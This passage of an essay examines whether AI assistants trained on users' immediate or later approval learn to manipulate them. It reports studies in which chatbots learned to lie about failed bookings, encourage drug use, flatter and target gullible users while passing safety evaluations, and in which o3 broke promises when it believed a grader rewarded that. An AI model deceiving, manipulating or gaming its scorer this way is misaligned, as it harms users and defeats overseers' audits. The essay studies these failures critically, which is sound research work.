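which they measure in bits. Someone who can be certain of attaining any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring favors dependable abilities: two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals at even odds give 0. The system doesn't try to learn which goals the person actually has. Heitzig and Potham consider this an advantage, since people's goals change and are hard to identify from outside. Rosy summaries would earn the system little here, because they don't widen what Lena can do.

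The drawback is that unwanted options count as much as wanted ones. Suppose there are eleven possible goals. Lena has already attained one, another is to play in a quartet, and the other nine are professional qualifications that don't interest her. The chances below are invented.

| Five-year plan | Chance of the quartet | Chance of each qualification | Lena's power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | 0.9 | 0.1 | log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.09) ≈ 0.93 |
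| Evening courses | 0.1 | 0.7 | log₂(1 + 0.01 + 4.41) ≈ 2.44 |

The system would send Lena to evening classes in bookkeeping. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the goals, since listing each grade of musical proficiency separately would favor the cello. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that raising a form of empowerment helps people get what they want on average, but the proof assumes that their possible wants are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and Lena's are not.

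Pursuing any project also uses up options. Five years spent practising for a quartet can't be spent building boats, and someone who kept every option open would never join a quartet. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer would face a real decision. A life-design system built this way might book Lena's lessons and transcribe her parts very well, but it would stop at the choice of a project, which is where she had asked for help.

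Widening one person's options can narrow another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the setup. Lena's sister might find that every free evening now depends on the rehearsal schedule. Heitzig and Potham would count the sister's power too, and give more weight to whoever has less power.

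### Who chooses the standard

Someone has to choose each of these standards, which raises the charge of paternalism again. The charge is strongest against measured well-being. If Lena knowingly prefers five anxious, absorbing years of cello to five pleasant ones, a system scored on her mood works against what she wants. Empowerment seems more neutral, but someone still has to list the goals, set the discount for delay and decide how much inequality between people matters.

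Edelman and colleagues reply that their models resemble a grammar, which limits what can count as a value without dictating which values anyone should hold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for each kind of system. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a similar idea, in which people with different values deliberate fairly and settle on principles they can all endorse. AI systems would approximate that process when time or computing power is short. Some evidence suggests that people accept such procedures. Edelman and colleagues report that when researchers tried one on a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

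That kind of agreement is a good basis for rules about the system's conduct. A ban on misleading summaries restricts the company and leaves Lena free to play the cello or watch television. The same agreement is a much worse basis for deciding how she should spend her evenings, since she has no obvious reason to accept the majority's idea of a good retirement.

The 89% figure is an approval rating. Ellis and colleagues likewise tested their coding assistant by asking 18 people which version they preferred, and 78% chose the one trained for empowerment. Researchers who reject approval as a target still rely on it to show that their alternative works, which is consistent because they use it only as a test.

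### Using several measures at once

A developer who can't decide between standards might combine Lena's endorsement, her well-being score and a blind test of her playing. How well this protects her depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose the three scores start equal, and the system can raise them in four ways that take these invented amounts of effort.

| What the system does | What rises | Cost per point |
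|---|---|---|
| Makes the whole project better | All three scores | 6 |
| Drills her for the playing test | Playing test | 4 |
| Brightens her memory of the five years | Endorsement | 1 |
| Cheers her up before each questionnaire | Well-being | 2 |

If the developer averages the scores, a better project raises the average by one point for 6 units of effort. Raising endorsement alone by three points raises the average by the same amount for 3 units, so the system works on her memory. If the developer counts only the lowest score, the system has to raise all three. Drilling her and then covering up how she feels about it takes 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 units, so improving the project now takes less effort.

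The margin is small. If the system becomes twice as good at influencing her, the last two items take half as much effort, and the shortcut takes 5.5 units. Counting the lowest score made manipulation take more effort, but the incentive to manipulate her returns once the system is persuasive enough.

Adding more questionnaires would do little to help. A system that has taught Lena to describe her life more brightly raises her scores on all of them at once, so several questionnaires give roughly the same protection as one. The playing test is different because the teachers never hear from the system. However, most of what matters to Lena can't be judged by anything like a blind recording, and relying heavily on the few things that can would distort the project in a different way. If arthritis stopped her playing from improving in the third year, the playing test would become her lowest score,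 and the system would get no credit for helping her find something else she loved.

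## Evidence from trained systems

Some researchers have tested the critics' prediction by training language models on people's approval, and others have studied what people approve of. Nearly all of this evidence concerns immediate approval. A system trained on Lena's answer in year five would learn from a different kind of judgment, so its developers can't assume the same results.

### Training on simulated users

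*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) was the first direct demonstration that a chatbot can learn to manipulate the users who rate it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users, who rated its replies, and the researchers trained it toward the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones. Other language models played the users, since repeating the experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

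In the first of four settings, users of a therapy chatbot described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them to give in. In the second, users of a booking assistant wanted a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and tended to give better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

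Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York given the weather. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views.

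These results are partly built into the experiment, because the simulated users rewarded the harmful replies. The model also learned to choose its targets precisely, which is more worrying. Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Each conversation came with a short description of the user, and the descriptions of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

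A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 60% of users give an honest reply a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply gets one from 95% of gameable users but only 30% of the others.

| Policy | Thumbs-up from the 2% | Thumbs-up from the 98% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Flatter everyone | 95% | 30% | 31.3% |
| Flatter only the 2% | 95% | 60% | 60.7% |

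Flattering everyone would sharply lower the ratings, so the policy that earns the highest ratings is to distinguish gameable users from the rest. A developer would see the overall rating rise by 0.7 points. A reviewer reading 100 random conversations would expect to find about two with gameable users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. A life-design system would also know far more about its users than a short description could convey. Lena said on her first day that she had plenty of time and no firm idea what to do with it.

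Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and their scores were often the same as before training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained and original models scored the same. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

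The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of traveling instead. Although human reviewers might have caught more, training would still have favored any highly rated manipulation they missed.

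When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This makes a life-design system's stated reasoning less useful as a check on the system. If the developers of Lena's system asked it why it left the bad weeks out of her monthly summaries, it might answer that she needed encouragement, which would tell them little about why training had favored the omission.

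All of these results come from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of real people responding in these ways would be enough to cause the problem. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, which used real people in a lower-stakes setting. It found that training on human evaluators' ratings can make models better at misleading those evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards. A newer one might be better at spotting gameable users, or its safety training might hold up better.

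### What real users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automatic classifiers to look for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By their definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

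A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They identified potential for reality distortion when the AI confirms a dubious belief, for example by telling someone that neighbors and police are conspiring against them. They identified potential for value judgment distortion when a person lets the AI decide who is right or wrong, and for action distortion when a person lets it make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

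Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Rates also varied widely by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the topic closest to a life-design system's work, had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was less than 1% for conversations about software development, which made up roughly 40% of the total.

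Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held across topics. The researchers could not tell how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who likes being told what to do may both ask for it and rate generously. A conversation can also have potential for distortion without causing harm. For example, a person can ask for the full wording of a breakup message and get one that says exactly what they mean.

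In a few conversations the harm seems to have actually happened, and here the ratings split.

| What happened | Share of the 1.5 million conversations | Thumbs-up rate in the rated sample | What people said afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took up a distorted belief | 0.048% | Above average | Most went on believing it |
| Acted against their own values | 0.018% | Well below average | Many regretted it |

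Most people in the second row had sent lovers, relatives or former partners messages that Claude wrote for them. Many regretted it almost at once, and some wrote that "it wasn't me". The people in the first row had come to believe in things like elaborate conspiracies. Some had ended relationships or lost money over it, but most showed no regret, so looking for regret would not have identified most of them as harmed.

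The method exaggerates this contrast because regret was one of the signs the classifier used to identify people who had acted against their values. Someone who sent a false-sounding message and never complained would usually not have been counted. The result about beliefs is less circular, because the classifier could identify those cases from what people did because of a false belief. But Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, and some of these people may have changed their minds later.

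The difference makes sense, though, because people can see the consequences of a message they send, such as a reply that never comes, while a false belief also changes how they read the evidence against it. If the life-design system wrote the email in which Lena told her sister she no longer had time for their evenings together, Lena might well regret sending it by year five. If the system instead convinced her that she had a rare gift for the cello, that belief would probably make her endorsement stronger.

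Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect of flattery experimentally. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed what a person had done or planned 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the poster each time, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

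In the most realistic of three experiments in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot were GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked with the flattering version were afterward more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point (10%).

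Participants nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". In another of the experiments, which used invented conflicts, people rated a reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much as when they thought a person had.

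The comparison chatbot was a critic rather than a neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from the critic making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live experiment, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The effects were larger in the invented conflicts, which avoid that problem because outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The experiments show which way training on people's ratings would push a model, although they didn't train one on those ratings.

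### Two companies that trained on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, fueled their anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings and changing how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

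OpenAI's checks failed much as the published tests had for Williams and colleagues. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

That trial tested the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass. Developers of a life-design system would make the same mistake if they trained it on users' year-five answers and then cited a survey of those users as proof that it worked.

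OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed to the episode. But it involved a very large number of real users, and the outcome was consistent with the simulations.

A less dramatic case comes from Meta's social chatbots, which people use for company and entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The developers trained reward models on people's preferences between replies and trained the chatbot to score well on those models. They then tested each new version on a random share of users for a week to see whether it increased use. They also tried thumbs-up ratings, but used them only to help choose training examples. They call it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

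Most versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but the twelfth did not. On conversations with the public, the reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from inside the company, the figure was only 43.7%. Engagement among active users fell 2.9%, and the new version used far more emojis. The developers concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model. They decided to keep the rate below 65% for any new version, and the next three versions did better.

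This is an example of Goodhart's law in a commercial product. Encouragingly, Meta's developers noticed the problem and fixed it, which they could do because they had results on the measure they cared about within a week. Developers of a life-design system would have to wait five years for theirs. At Meta's pace, they would release more than 50 versions before getting the first users' results, and until then they could judge each version only by the reward model's scores. Meta's developers also used engagement as both their goal and their measure of success, so their results don't show whether users were better off.

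### Siding with the scorer

In all these cases, training could simply have strengthened whichever habits happened to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for a more general tendency called reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its work.

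Simply telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because a capable model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They took two copies of it and trained each on a large set of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards some behavior and developers who want the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure of reward-seeking is then

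gap = (how often the first copy shows the behavior) − (how often the second copy does).

A model that follows its developers has a negative gap, and a model that follows the grader has a positive one.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

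| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would score well, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where refusing to falsify regulatory reports has bad consequences for the model. As training went on, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on questions of coding style, though the strength of the trend varied by task. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and developers, the gap changed much less.

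An automatic scorer graded these versions of o3, and the public never used them. The result still bears on life-design systems, because their developers would also train them on an automatic scorer, the reward model that predicts what users will say in year five. Suppose Lena says in her second winter that she wants to give up the cello, and the system has learned to predict high scores for users who persist. A reward-seeking system would act on that prediction and talk her into another term of lessons.

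Reward-seeking would also make audits less informative. If the late version of o3 had believed its examiners were scoring honesty, it would have looked the more trustworthy of the two. A life-design system with the same tendency might write honest summaries as long as it expected an auditor to read them.

### Training that reduces flattery

Developers can also train models to flatter less. Anthropic did this for Claude's relationship advice, apparently with some success. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a reward model that predicts which replies people would prefer, which had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. If the preference model had favored disempowering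 replies, as users do, their share should have risen as the sets grew. It barely changed, which suggests that the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged them, so a developer who wanted fewer would have to train for that separately.

These results count against the idea that every system trained on human judgments drifts toward manipulation. They are weaker evidence about approval as the sole target, because training in both cases also used a standard other than what users liked. OpenAI's account of its update is consistent with this, since the problem arose when the company gave users' ratings more weight relative to its main reward signal.

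### What a later answer would have caught

OpenAI's diagnosis supports the case for training on endorsement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. If the problem was collecting feedback too early, collecting it later should help.

Optimizing for reflective endorsement would clearly help with some of the harms above. A traveler with a fictitious booking will find out at the airport, and someone whom a chatbot encouraged to go back to drugs will probably not endorse that advice a year later. But it would not stop the booking assistant from talking a user out of going to New York. That user stays home, never learns that the tool failed, and may remember the assistant as thoughtful. Similarly, someone who refused to apologize to a friend after talking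 with the flattering chatbot might lose the friend and blame the friend.

Waiting therefore exposes only the deceptions that later events contradict. In the veto experiment, when the judge blocked lies about bookings, the model switched to a form of influence that the judge didn't recognize. Training on Lena's answer in year five might similarly eliminate promises she could check and favor influence she never finds out about. This is an inference from one setting with simulated users, but it fits what Sharma and colleagues saw in people who had adopted false beliefs.

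Training on later answers might also produce less manipulation, because such answers would be far scarcer and long-term influence is hard to learn. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two, apparently because the training became unstable. Better methods may change that result, and a reward model can supply as many predicted answers as developers want. However, none of these studies has shown a system learning to influence a person over years.

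Published studies that train a model on real users' delayed or considered judgments are hard to find. The closest work is on hindsight training, in which people or models rate advice after seeing how it would turn out. A developer could get more direct evidence by training one copy of a system on thumbs-up ratings of its proposals for eight-week projects, and another on what people say three months after finishing them. Interviewers who had no part in the training could then ask both groups of users what they had done, what they had given up for it and what the system had told them along the way, and check the answers against the transcripts. The comparison would give supporters of endorsement evidence they now lack if the second copy proposed better projects, but it would support the critics if that copy had mainly become better at telling people that things had gone well.

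## Whether a later or better-informed self is a safer judge

Lena's judgment depends on what she believes about the project and on the standards she judges it by, and a system can influence both. A common reply to the worry about manipulation is that developers should get a better judgment from her, but most of the proposed ways to do this protect only one of the two. Developers could ask her after she has seen how things turned out, or before the system has had any chance to change her. They could also try to work out what she would say if she knew everything relevant, or give her an AI to help her think.

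### Asking once the consequences are in

People who rate advice on the spot have to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by having evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing what would happen to someone who acted on it. A language model simulates these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and might hurt people.

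Their main test was an online shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking the chatbot, which has the full list of features. The customer then buys one or leaves. Leaving scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. The score for buying a suitable product is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $2,000 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.5.

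Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation and another on ratings from customers who had also learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Language models played the customers. With Llama-2-7B, a small open model, training on immediate ratings produced near-maximum satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but customers' actual scores averaged −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average score was higher, at 0.18. In one example, the first version told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, and the second said that none of the three had it.

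The researchers then had 200 people shop with two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the conversation, although one had served them far worse. This is good evidence that asking people for ratings later removes some deception.

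The method works because the simulator never receives what the chatbot told the customer. A false claim that a television has 8K can change what the customer believes, but the simulated television still lacks it. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect its errors. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, customers' scores still averaged 0.12.

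They also show mathematically that a longer look ahead brings the evaluator's judgment closer to that of someone who has seen every consequence. If γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and the evaluator sees N steps beyond the conversation, the consequences still out of sight can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ).

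Five years may not be long enough by this measure. If each year of an endless future counts nine tenths as much as the year before, the first five years carry only about 41% of the total weight.

A more serious limit is that the mathematics assumes the person's preferences are fixed. They were also fixed in the experiment, because the researchers told each shopper what to look for, and nothing the chatbot said could change the requirement for 8K resolution. Nobody gives Lena a requirement like that, so a system that can't hide from her that she plays badly can still persuade her that playing well never mattered.

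People looking back also learn only about the option they took. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable television would not have been penalized. Simulation could help Lena by also showing her five years in a boatyard. But a simulator that ignored her weekly conversations with the system would leave out much of what was going to change her, and if it included them, the system would again influence her judgment.

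### Whether later gladness is a reason to choose

Lena's approval could be a poor guide to what she should have chosen even if she had no false beliefs. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts from an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a movie:

1. Tomorrow I will be glad if I spend tonight on the paper.
2. So the paper is what I should spend tonight on.

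Expecting to be glad of a choice later can be a poor reason to make it, even though the reasoning looks sensible. A fourteen-year-old girl could reason that if she has a child now, she will love the child and be glad, so she should have one now. Harman thinks the girl should clearly wait.

The young mother's later gladness is hard to fault. Harman has already set aside cases in which the gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, such as when a drug makes people happy with terrible decisions. The mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and she can still reasonably prefer that her child exists.

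Harman therefore looks for an unstated premise. Filled in, the argument runs:

1. Later I will be glad I made this choice, and my preference will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse informed and no worse at judging value, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
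4. So I should make it.

Harman rejects the second premise. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change when someone comes to love a particular person. The girl doesn't yet have a child to love, so she lacks the reason that would later justify her preference. Harman also uses the example of parents who leave a baby's deafness untreated and come to love the adult their child becomes. That example is more controversial, because it assumes the parents should have preferred treatment.

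The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. Harman argues that being glad either way doesn't make both choices reasonable. Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, yet she would be intensely glad to have it, because she couldn't bear the thought of that child not existing. If she stopped at four, she would feel only the mild satisfaction of having been prudent. A system that maximized endorsement would recommend having the fifth child.

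The same thing could happen to Lena on a smaller scale. She may love the other three members of her quartet and be unable to imagine life without them. That would be reasonable, but it wouldn't show that the cello was the best proposal on the first day. Scoring a system on her answer in year five would reward it for proposing projects that create strong attachments, even over projects that suited her better.

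Harman thinks later gladness is usually good evidence for a choice, because people are usually glad of a choice when it turned out better than the alternative. It is not good evidence when the gladness comes from something else, such as misleading information, love for someone the choice brought into the person's life, or an inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

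One objection to Harman's counterexamples is that they all depend on love. She answers that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to trust it in the remaining cases. That shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show how far to discount Lena's gladness at having learned to hear the viola's part. Harman's example closest to Lena's case is someone who joins the Army Reserves and comes to value toughness and respect for authority, traits that person doesn't currently want. She thinks the reasoning fails there too, but admits this is less obvious.

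The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the test from *Nudge*, whether people are better off as judged by themselves, may not settle choices about such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they go. Sunstein had already conceded this about other choices. Paul and Sunstein add that looking directly at welfare might not settle the matter either, because the goods in two very different lives may be hard to compare.

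Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a case where the test seems to give the wrong answer. Someone prefers to stay childless and values the time this leaves for friends and volunteering. The government nudges them into adopting, and they come to love the child and are glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government knew it would change what the person wanted from life. Lena had no settled preference against the cello, so a system that proposed it would override much less. But her later approval would be equally poor evidence of whether the developers had been right to propose it.

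### Defending choices one did not make

Harman's argument assumes that people know what they chose. Experiments on "choice blindness" give reason to doubt even this. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which participants picked the face they found more attractive from two photographs. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. Otherwise they mostly accepted the face and gave reasons for choosing it.

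Other researchers have found similar rates. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerized version in Singapore, people noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents noticed about 10%, whether or not the choice had much to do with them, while younger children noticed roughly half. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people noticed 18.9%, and warnings helped them notice sooner but not more often. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people caught 40.5% of alterations to their own earlier ratings, and poor memory alone did not seem to explain the ones they missed.

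In Singapore, people's preferences also moved toward faces they had rejected but believed they had chosen. This is cleaner evidence that choosing changes preferences than an ordinary comparison of ratings before and after a choice. Someone who picks a face and later rates it higher may have liked it more all along than their first rating showed, but that doesn't explain a higher rating for a face they rejected. The shift lasted for minutes and was gone when the researchers checked days or weeks later. However, a life-design system talks to Lena every week and could renew such an effect shortly before each survey.

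Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people in these experiments notice the swap and say nothing. They asked 41 participants to choose from pairs of photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each participant's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet and wrongly picked very few others. Swapped pictures also made their pupils widen, a common sign of surprise, even when they went on to explain the choice as if it were theirs.

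Ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap. Nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the pictures in front of them. This partly fits the earlier work, in which adolescents identified over half of the swaps in retrospect. But Grassi and colleagues swapped more choices than most experimenters do and gave people five seconds to look at each picture, which made the swaps easier to notice, so their results don't show that everyone in the original experiment knew.

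Both explanations are a problem for anyone who relies on Lena's verdict. If people don't notice, the system could tell her in year five that she had always wanted to make music, and she might supply the reasons herself. If people notice but keep quiet, she might remember that the cello was the system's idea and go along with its version to be polite. An interviewer could reduce the politeness by inviting her to correct the system's account. To catch real mistakes, the interviewer would also need a copy of what she said on the first day.

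### Asking the earlier self

Developers could use the first-day Lena as the judge, because nothing the system does later can alter standards she has already expressed. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *initial reward*. In their notation, θ₀ is the person's condition at the start, and it scores every step:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

Judging outcomes by a person's earlier standards can lock those standards in, as with the therapy chatbot that keeps Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought in place. The system may even have to intervene to preserve them. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. If he later regains the outlook he had before and objects to the theories, the system shows him another one anyway and converts him back, because it still scores outcomes by the preferences he had on the first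 day.

An objective that ignores changes in a person's standards can still reward an assistant for causing them. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but dislikes the life once he has it. His initial standards score poetry highly, so the assistant gets him started and keeps him at it, as it would under natural shifts reward. He grows more miserable the longer the plan runs, but his misery doesn't lower the assistant's score. The assistant is therefore rewarded for giving him the life he wanted, even though that life changes his standards.

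On the first day, Lena also has to rely on what the system tells her about the cello, like the shoppers who rated the chatbot before learning whether the television had 8K resolution.

Simulated hindsight could improve her judgment without changing her standards. Before she agreed, a simulator with no access to the system's pitch could show her a year of bad scales, a lonely second winter and a modest first concert. She would then judge those years by the standards she has now. This would protect her from both overselling and later persuasion, but simulating those years would be much harder than simulating the purchase of a television. Liang and colleagues say that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. She also could not learn from a simulation quite what it is like to play in a quartet, which may be what matters most to her.

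Another possibility is to require her approval both before and after. Pettigrew considers this rule for nudges because it would stop the government from nudging the contentedly childless person into adopting, but he argues that it fails too. Derek's case shows one way it could fail. An assistant that released him from poetry just before the final evaluation would have his approval before and after a period he hated. Asking him during that period would reveal that he hated it. But if the system needed Lena's approval at every point, it would have to drop the project in her second winter, even if she would have been right to continue.

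### Asking an idealized self

Philosophers have long been drawn to the idea that the best judge of a person's life is an improved version of that person. Ideal-adviser theories hold that what is good for Lena is what a fully informed and fully rational Lena would want for her as she actually is. This adviser would know what both five years of playing the cello and five years of working in a boatyard were like, and she would not be swayed by flattery.

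In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for humanity as a whole, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal is roughly that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, where their wishes would then agree.

Carroll and colleagues group this proposal with other forms of what they call *privileged reward*, in which the designer picks one set of standards, θ*, as correct and uses it to score every step. Pettigrew reads the test from *Nudge* as an appeal to an idealized judge, who has all the evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought. He imagines a person who pays £140 a month into a pension and could be nudged to pay £200. Whether the idealized version of this person would approve depends on how much they care about the distant future,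 and experts disagree about whether caring very little about it is irrational.

The same disagreement could decide Lena's project. Suppose she would enjoy each year of two projects by these invented amounts:

| Project | Years 1 to 5 | Total if all years count equally | Total if each year counts half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | −4, −1, 3, 5, 6 | 9 | −2.75 |
| Record-listening club | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.94 |

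The idealized Lena chooses the cello if the developers treat her impatience as an error and remove it, and the club if they treat it as part of who she is. Both versions know all the facts and calculate correctly.

Idealizing a person also doesn't reverse a change in what they value. Pettigrew's adoptive parent could have every relevant fact and unlimited time, and would still prefer a life with the child. Developers would therefore have to say whether they were idealizing Lena as she was on the first day or as she was in year five, and more information might never bring the two to agree.

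They would also need to distinguish what the idealized Lena would enjoy from what she would advise. A perfectly patient Lena might love two years of practising scales. If the actual Lena can never become that patient, a system that scored her life by the idealized Lena's tastes would give her two years of boredom. Ideal-adviser theories avoid this by using what the adviser would want for the real person, but the adviser's verdict is then harder to predict, because she has to understand someone quite unlike herself.

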